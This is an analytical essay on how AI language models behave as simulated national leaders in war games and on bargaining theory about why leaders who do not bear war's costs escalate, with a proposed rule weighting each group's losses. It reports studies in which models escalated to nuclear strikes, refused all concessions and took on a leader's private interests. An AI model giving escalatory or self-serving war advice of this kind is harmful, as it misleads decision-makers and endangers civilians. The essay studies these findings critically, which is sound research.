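In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign policy decision-makers in simulations that included invasions and cyberattacks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed significant escalation at first. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In a policy brief for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the team cited a 2021 finding that heavily computer-automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

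The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, and had language models simulate the experts' teams in the same game. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario.

These models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne had three newer models play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

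| Model | Reached a tactical nuclear strike or higher | Reached a threat against cities or higher | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. Payne counts all of these as nuclear use, although a model could reach that level by threatening cities, which ranks above a tactical strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. After one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

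GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He also thinks models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

Critics have focused on a rule in the game that gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the ladder. According to a LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, this rule caused two of the three full nuclear wars, as Payne also reports. GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions in both cases, but only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer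 reviewed. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, some commentators wrongly treated the study as proof that AI will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

A much larger study found less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use in less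 than 2% of its answers.

The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Across all models, the nuclear share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models therefore seem to take on some of what they know about the state they advise, as a system that copies its principal would. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias, because some may reflect real doctrine.

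### Why escalation does not reveal bias

A decision-maker may escalate because it discounts the costs of war, expects to win, fears an attack or sees no deal on offer. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, a leader with a bias of 3 and a 40% chance of winning attacks, and so does an unbiased leader with a 70% chance. An observer who sees only the attack cannot tell whether the leader is biased.

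Payne's rules would have pushed an unbiased player to escalate. Each turn, the player who chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. The rules tracked military losses but not civilian deaths. In one scenario, the prompt included the claims that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In Baliga and colleagues' model, even the fearful citizen would attack if he believed these claims.

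The absence of concessions is equally hard to interpret. Under these rules, conceding meant losing territory, and no treaty bound the other side to stop afterwards, so refusing to concede could be sensible.

Jensen and colleagues' questions had no option for bargaining either. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time they did. Fixed choices can therefore make a model look less willing to compromise than it is.

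A model's restraint is also weak evidence of how it weighs the human cost of war. In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match a rival's move or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions across the English-language scenarios. A model might avoid nuclear weapons because it gives great weight to the people they would kill, or because its training taught it to avoid the subject.

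### A test that varies only who suffers

The closest existing test is Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025). He told GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, that it led a country considering an invasion, and asked it for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade). He varied seven facts about the war, tested every combination in five scenarios, and ran each one 100 times.

Strong public support at home raised the score by 25.6 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 22.9. Heavy losses among the country's own soldiers lowered it by 7.6 points, and heavy civilian losses in the invaded country lowered it by 5.7. Chupilkin finds it concerning that the humanitarian cost mattered least.

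That ranking may be an artifact of the numbers he chose. The options were at most 1,000 or at least 10,000 deaths for soldiers, and at most 5,000 or at least 10,000 for civilians. If the model took these figures literally, each extra thousand deaths lowered the score by about 0.8 points for soldiers and 1.1 for foreign civilians, so a foreign civilian's death counted for more than a soldier's.

The effect of public support is more worrying. A 40-point rise in support outweighed at least 9,000 extra deaths among the country's soldiers by more than three to one. Public support could be evidence that citizens would gain from the war, but a politician who wants to stay in office would also look at it. A model told to play a leader may be adopting a leader's private interests.

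Other models differed. In a scenario that resembled Russia's threat to Ukraine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted about seven times as strongly to the deaths of its own side's soldiers as to the deaths of foreign civilians, while Claude 3 Haiku reacted about three times as strongly to the civilians' deaths as to the soldiers'.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of a prompt's language by varying nothing else. Two fictional nations compete for a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The experiment fixes the first nine rounds, so the model decides only the tenth. Jensen and colleagues, who name the author as Touchent, report that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

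The setup also helps test which costs a model takes into account. The nuclear power faces no retaliation and wins at once if it launches. A system that counted only its own country's gains and losses would launch every time, so a model that holds back must either give some weight to the other side's people or follow a rule against nuclear use.

A test for discounted costs could combine these designs. Every version would describe the same dispute, with a 60% chance of winning, a financial cost of 3% of the prize and a binding peace offer. Only the deaths would differ between versions. Some would have none, and others would have 10,000 among the country's soldiers, its civilians, the enemy's soldiers or the enemy's civilians. Within each version, researchers would vary the offer to find the smallest share of the prize the system accepts.

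If a war would cause no deaths, an unbiased system should accept a settlement of 0.57, which is its country's expected winnings minus the financial cost. Suppose it would accept 0.50 if 10,000 of its country's soldiers would die, and 0.55 if 10,000 enemy civilians would die instead. The deaths lower the settlement by 0.07 and 0.02, so the system gives an enemy civilian's death 29% of the weight of the death of one of its country's soldiers. This ratio doesn't depend on any agreed value for a life. A system that ignored deaths would insist on 0.57 in all three cases.

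Researchers could use the same method to measure the weight the system puts on gains, with part of the spoils going to the treasury in some versions and to the president's family in others. They could also tell the system to serve either the president or all citizens, and compare its answers to see whether the instruction affected its bias.

The test would need many repetitions, with the options in random order, and human experts should answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even with these precautions, the results might not carry over to a real crisis. In Touchent's experiment, several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike and engaged only when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

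### What AI decides in war today

No state has announced that an AI system will decide whether it goes to war. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though it does not specify that a machine would make the decision.

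These promises might weaken if automation proved useful in a crisis. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. A hawkish negotiator with real authority can win concessions for the same reason.

AI has a much larger role in choosing targets. By 2024, 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then crashes into a target. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most need no human control after launch. They also argue that the "human in the loop" is increasingly someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target that a system called Lavender had marked. The army denied that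 it used AI to identify militants.

Choosing targets in a war that people have started is different from starting one, but automated weapons at a border could also start one. Critch and Tsimerman imagine governments that program red lines into their drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. One fleet's automatic response crosses another's red line, and leaders find it hard to stop the fighting without looking weak. The scenario is fictional, but the danger it describes does not depend on how gains and losses are weighted, because a programmed red line does not weigh them and so has no political bias to correct.

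AI probably affects decisions on force today mostly through advice. Payne says that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. An AI adviser can cause a war without having any authority or a stake in the outcome. In the main example, an unbiased leader would not attack with a 55% chance of winning. If the system wrongly estimates the chance at 65%, he starts a war that he and his country can expect to be worse off for fighting.

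AI advice that changes from run to run is also easy for a biased leader to exploit. In 24% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On such prompts, a leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could sometimes get it by asking again.

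## Making decision-makers count the costs that others bear

Better advice does not help if a leader has no reason to care about the losses it describes. In the bargaining model, a remedy can raise the leader's cost share λ, reduce his private gain g from war, or give the decision to someone with a different λ and g. Reformers have tried all three on human leaders, mostly without success.

### Making the cost personal

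In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, published *Preventing nuclear war* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that people who focus on weapons overlook how leaders think about using them. An officer follows the US president with a case containing the nuclear launch codes. Fisher suggested implanting the codes next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer personally.

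In *The Heart of Deterrence*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) quotes the reply of Fisher's friends at the Pentagon. They thought that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that he "might never push the button".

Killing the volunteer would be a private cost of launching, so it works like a negative g. If a president minded it as much as losing 0.05 of the prize in the earlier example, he would accept a settlement 0.05 worse before launching. That cost is the same whether the strike kills a thousand people or ten million, so by itself it would not make him more careful about the size of the strike. Fisher also wanted the president to "realize what death is" and so give more weight to the millions he would not see.

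The physicist Owen Chamberlain proposed something similar in the mid-1980s. Each superpower's 200 most important political and military figures would send a family member, such as a child or a nephew, to live in the other superpower. Wellerstein sees this as a cure for moral hazard, since leaders may have a bunker while their citizens do not. The exchange would make each leader feel part of the enemy's losses, much as royal marriages seem to have done. Because both sides would send relatives, neither would become more reluctant to fight than the other. Chamberlain called the idea a gimmick, and neither government adopted it.

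### Letting voters decide

In the mid-1930s Louis Ludlow, a Democratic congressman from Indiana, proposed a constitutional amendment under which a declaration of war would take effect only after a majority of voters confirmed it in a referendum. The rule would not apply if an enemy invaded the United States. According to Waxman (2019), in *Remembering the Ludlow Amendment*, many Americans believed at the time that a jingoistic press and munitions makers had pushed their country into the First World War.

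Ludlow's referendum would have moved the decision to go to war from Congress to the median voter. His first draft also included a clause to spread the economic costs of war and cap the arms industry's returns. That clause would have reduced private gains from war, but he soon dropped it.

Polls put support for a referendum on war at about three quarters of the public. Support rose after Japanese aircraft bombed the American gunboat Panay in China in December 1937. A majority of the House, 218 members, signed a petition to bring the amendment to the floor. On January 10, 1938, the House refused to take it up, by 209 votes to 188. The New Zealand Herald's *War Referendum* (1938) reported that 55 of the signers had changed sides. A win that day would only have opened the debate, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that 188 votes were far short of the two-thirds majority an amendment needs.

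The debate in the Congressional Record (1938) was partly about who fights and pays for wars. Speaker William Bankhead read out a letter in which President Roosevelt wrote that the amendment would encourage other nations to think they could violate American rights "with impunity". Hamilton Fish of New York replied that those who "carry the muskets" and those who pay the bills had a right to decide.

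The bargaining model partly supports Roosevelt. In the earlier example, a leader who bears 20 percent of the cost rejects any share below 0.58, while voters who bear the full cost accept 0.50. If the other state makes the last offer, it can therefore take 0.08 more from a country that votes on war. Roosevelt's belief that the amendment would also make war more likely follows only if other governments overestimate how much Americans would concede.

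A referendum also takes into account only the costs that the median voter bears. She may be too old for the draft and pay less tax than average. Fish's revised text also exempted attacks that were "immediately threatened", and someone in government would have had to judge when that was so. The text covered "warfare overseas", but Edouard Izac, another supporter, assured the House that the president could still send the fleet and the marines wherever he wanted.

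### Drafts and war taxes

Restoring the draft is meant to raise λ by putting at risk the children of more of the people who decide on war and more of their voters. Charles Rangel introduced a bill to restore the draft in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. In *Calling for Shared Sacrifice in the War on Terror* (2004), he proposed drafting people aged 18 to 26 and requiring civilian service from those the armed forces did not need. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), he wanted to draw attention to the disproportionate number of minority and low-income soldiers.

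A month before the 2004 election, Republican leaders, who opposed Rangel's bill to renew the draft, brought it to a vote to end rumors that President Bush was secretly planning a draft. The New York Sun's *Rangel Votes Against Own Bill to Renew Draft* reports that the bill lost 402 to 2 after 40 minutes of debate, with Rangel voting against it in protest.

Even if it had passed, the effect on λ might have been small, because the armed forces would have needed only a fraction of each age group and the rest would have served safely as civilians. Legislators with draft-age sons voted against the draft more clearly than they voted against hawkish policy in general, and countries with conscription do not seem to start fewer disputes.

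A war tax would raise the monetary part of λ. In Caverley's setting, the median voter's cost share was about 0.48 when the state borrowed and she counted 20 years of payments. Taxing her immediately instead of borrowing would raise it to 0.64. To raise it to 1, the state would have to tax her as much as a rich person, which few supporters of war taxes want.

A tax imposed after a war has begun may shorten the war, but it cannot affect the decision to start it. Congress added a 10% surcharge to income taxes in June 1968, more than three years after the first American combat troops landed in Vietnam. In November 2009, David Obey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, proposed a surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan, but the House never voted on it.

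Drafts and war taxes are politically difficult because they would reduce the comfort of the people who would have to adopt them. In 1917, the House refused to make its own members subject to the draft.

### Requiring the legislature's consent

Legislative approval works by requiring two parties to agree, so war happens only if the more reluctant one prefers it. It doesn't change anyone's λ. Suppose the president has a cost share of 0.2 and the legislature one of 0.6. Alone, the president would reject any offer below 0.58 and fight. If the legislature must also agree, the country fights only if the offer is below 0.54.

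Requiring legislative approval for war works only if the legislature decides before the fighting starts. In 2026, President Trump went to war with Iran without a vote in Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution, he had until May 1 to obtain approval or withdraw. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that a ceasefire had stopped the countdown to that deadline, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*. The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?* reports that Trump then declared the hostilities "terminated", although attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued.

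On June 23, the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House resolution directing Trump to withdraw, the first time both chambers had passed such a measure. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Its legal force is disputed because it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, and Trump ignored it. A resolution that does go to the president can be vetoed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A president who starts a war alone can therefore continue it without majority support in Congress, and unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to stop him, whether he does so depends on his own λ.

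Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections on November 3, and many voters named the war and its economic effects among their main concerns. But Trump could not run again, so the immediate losses fell on legislators in his party. Sixteen days after the election, the Senate rejected another Iran war powers resolution by 48 votes to 51, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

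Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*, reports that Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January, are considering using the budget instead. Refusing to fund the war shifts the burden to its supporters, because a spending bill fails if either chamber rejects it. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, sees no direct way to end the conflict even after the election.

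The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. In June 2025, during Israeli and American strikes on Iran, the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst surveyed Americans with military training. Only 32% thought the president should keep this authority.

### A rule that weighs each group's losses

A human leader has to feel a cost, or fear its consequences, before he counts it. An AI system can count a cost because its designers gave it a weight. Suppose a system values war by the rule

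p − (v₁k₁ + v₂k₂ + v₃k₃ + …),

where p is the expected gain from fighting, each k is the cost of war to one group, and each v is the weight the system gives that group. The result is also the smallest share of the prize that the system will accept instead of war.

The table applies this rule to state 1 in the earlier example, where its chance of winning is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.10. The split of those costs between soldiers and civilians is illustrative.

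| Group | Cost of war | Weight: leader with λ = 0.2 | Weight: system that counts home costs | Weight: system that also half-counts the enemy's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1's soldiers | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| State 1's civilians | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| State 2's soldiers | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2's civilians | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smallest share state 1 accepts | | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

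If both states give full weight to their own costs, the bargaining range returns to 0.50–0.70, compared with 0.58–0.62 for leaders with a cost share of 0.2. If state 1's system also gives half weight to state 2's costs, the range widens to 0.45–0.70. If the war would also cost a neighboring country 0.02, and state 1's system gave that cost half weight too, the lower end of the range would fall to 0.44.

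This system counts the enemy's losses but not the enemy's share of the prize. It still bargains for its own country and gives up only a limited amount to avoid a war, unlike a system that counted both populations equally.

The wider range makes peace more likely. When only state 2 knows how strong the two armies are and state 1 makes a single demand, the chance of war is 87% for leaders with a cost share of 0.2 and 33% for leaders who feel the full costs. If only state 1's leaders also give half weight to the enemy's costs, the chance of war falls to 17%, because state 1 demands less.

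### What restraint costs a state

How much state 1's citizens lose when their system gives weight to foreigners' costs depends on who makes the last offer. If state 2 makes it and knows state 1's weights, it can offer barely more than 0.45 instead of the 0.50 it would have had to offer before, so state 1's citizens lose 0.05.

State 1 loses much less from the added weight if it makes the demand and is unsure of the two armies' strength. It can expect 0.567 on average with home costs alone and 0.563 with the added weight, so it gives up about 0.004 to halve the chance of war. The loss is small because the other side accepts a slightly smaller demand more often.

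A considerate system can also accept a peace that its own citizens would reject. Suppose leader 2 has a cost share of 0.2 and a private gain from war of 0.15, so he will concede at most 0.47. A system that counted only home costs would fight, because war is worth 0.50 to its country. The considerate system accepts an offer of 0.46, which leaves its country 0.04 worse off than war would but saves the two countries a combined loss of 0.20.

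A state may refuse to adopt, on its own, a system that makes its leaders count the costs that others bear. If a leader's bias toward war helps win concessions, removing that bias could leave the state with a worse bargain, which governments rarely accept to spare the other side's soldiers.

A designer could limit the loss by counting the enemy's costs only when the system considers starting a war. If state 2 threatened to attack, the system would ignore state 2's losses and accept no less than 0.50. This would protect a state from blackmail while still discouraging it from attacking. But governments often describe their own attacks as responses to a threat, and the Ludlow Amendment's exception for threatened attacks had the same weakness.

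### Adopting it on both sides

If both states give half weight to each other's costs, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.75. Its midpoint is still 0.60, so if each is equally likely to make the last offer, neither gives up anything on average. In the example with uncertain strength, the chance of war falls to zero.

Each government would still be tempted to change its weights secretly. Suppose state 2 stops counting state 1's losses and will now concede at most 0.70. State 1 still believes the limit is 0.75 and demands 0.74. State 2's system refuses, and they fight. If state 2 had made the change openly, state 1 would have asked for a little less than 0.70 and there would have been no war. Verifying the weights therefore prevents wars as well as unfair bargains.

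Inspectors would need to see the weights, confirm that the system in use was the one they had examined, and check that leaders followed its decisions. They would also need to see its estimates, because a system that gives the enemy's civilians half weight but estimates that none will die behaves like one that ignores them. Those estimates depend on secret war plans. Each side could instead test the other's system on fictional disputes that differ only in who would die, but this would not show what estimates the system used in a real crisis.

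### Estimates, weights and counts

A system that weights costs correctly can still make bad decisions if its forecasts are wrong. If state 1's cost of war is 0.10 but the system expects 0.05, it refuses any settlement below 0.55, just as a leader with a cost share of one half would. Planning for the most likely outcome can produce this error. Suppose there is an 80% chance that war will cost 0.05 and a 20% chance that it will cost 0.30. The most likely cost is 0.05, but the system should use the average, which is 0.10.

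Some costs are also hard to foresee. The war with Iran affected most Americans through higher gasoline and diesel prices, so a forecast limited to casualties would have missed the cost that voters complained about.

Somebody also has to choose the weights. If a government chooses them, the leader may discount the same losses as before. If citizens choose them, they may prefer hawkish settings to win concessions, and they may care little about foreigners. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which 2,957 Americans imagined that the United States was winning a ground war against Iran. They could continue the war, with expected American deaths ranging from 100 to 40,000, or end it with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

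Even when only 100 Americans would die, a significant share of respondents supported the larger strikes. Someone who cared only about deaths and chose to kill 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers would be giving an Iranian civilian's life less than 1/20,000 the weight of a soldier's. But some respondents had other motives, such as ending the war sooner. People with punitive views on domestic issues, such as support for the death penalty, were more willing to use the bomb. A system that learned its weights from these answers would learn the punitive motives too.

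Consulting everyone affected by a war, including the enemy's population, would correct some of this bias. In 2020, United Nations mediators used software to hold online discussions with hundreds of Yemenis and Libyans about what they wanted from peace. In a crisis, when there is no time for such discussions, software that models a population's preferences could in principle help leaders weigh people's losses. But people in dictatorships may hide their views, and a government would have a reason to exaggerate its losses if it knew that reporting them would soften an opponent.

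A system also needs something it can measure, and counted deaths are an obvious choice. In Russia's case, the named dead are about two fifths of the estimated total, so a system that counted only them would miss most of the deaths. It would also favor wars in which deaths go unrecorded, such as those fought by prisoners, or by robots with no journalists nearby. Counting deaths also leaves out the wounded.

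Adding up deaths avoids one human error, which is to give the same number of lives saved a different weight depending on the total at risk. In the nuclear experiments, people were less willing to use the bomb to reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

People reading the system's advice can still make bad judgments. Respondents in the same study later saw both nuclear strikes side by side. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that people appalled by a strike may come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative would kill millions. An adviser who wanted the smaller strike could therefore make it look acceptable by listing a much worse one beside it.

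### Commanders who overrule the system

If a leader can ignore the system, the choice between war and peace still depends on his own share of the costs. A government could instead let the system block an attack but never order one. War would then need the agreement of both the leader and the system, as it does when a legislature must approve it. In the example, a president with a cost share of 0.2 could no longer reject an offer of 0.55 and go to war if the system counted his country's costs in full.

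A leader could get around such a block by changing the estimates, replacing the people who set the weights, or asking an inconsistent model again until it gives the answer he wants. He could also deny that the rule applies, as the Trump administration did when it claimed that a ceasefire had stopped the War Powers clock.

An absolute block would be dangerous too, because a commander may have information that the system lacks. A compromise would let him overrule the system only with the legislature's consent and a written reason. Voters could at least learn from the reason which losses he had expected and chosen to accept. But a rival that expected him to overrule the system would bargain with him as if the system did not exist.

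### Rules for the decision and rules for the conduct

International law separates the decision to go to war from how the war is fought, and most rules that governments discuss for military AI cover only the fighting. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. A weapon can pass that review and then be used in a war that a settlement could have prevented. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, also cover only how wars are fought.

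Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose independent watchdogs in the command centers that run autonomous weapons, public reports on how the weapons perform, and international standards for how much autonomy to allow. These measures mainly govern how a war is fought, though public reports could help voters judge a war afterwards. Their proposal to keep soldiers alongside the machines does affect the decision to fight, but it doesn't make leaders count the enemy's losses.

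Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons specify who decides, but not which losses that person counts. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* goes further, calling on nuclear-armed states to adopt safeguards, training and decision-support systems that account for the limits of human judgment. A decision-support system that displayed both sides' expected deaths on the same scale would come close to the weighted rule. But it would guide the use of nuclear weapons in a war already under way, not the decision to start one.
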